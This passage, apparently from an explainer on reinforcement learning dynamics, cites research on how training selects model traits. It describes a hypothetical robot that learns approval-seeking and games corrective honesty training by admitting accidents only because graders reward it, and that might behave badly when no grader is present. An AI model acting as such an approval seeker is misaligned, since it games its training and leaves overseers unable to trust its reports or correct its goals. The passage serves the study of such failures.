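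Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, is a more general attempt to measure the pressures that make some traits more common during training. The researchers checked their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, on several models and training methods. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative.

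Developers normally correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by adding training examples in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions. This may fail if more varied training favours reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests. To teach the corridor robot honesty, for example, developers might add a hundred accidents to its training and reward it for admitting each one. An approval seeker would work out that these graders reward admissions, admit all hundred accidents, and receive the same reward as an honest robot.

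Without a grader, such a robot's behavior depends on how it thinks about approval. *Physics of RL* suggests in its comments that the robot might behave very badly, but might also ask what a good grader would reward if one existed. In the second case it would be close to an approval-directed agent, and whether it told the truth about the cup would depend on the grader it imagined.
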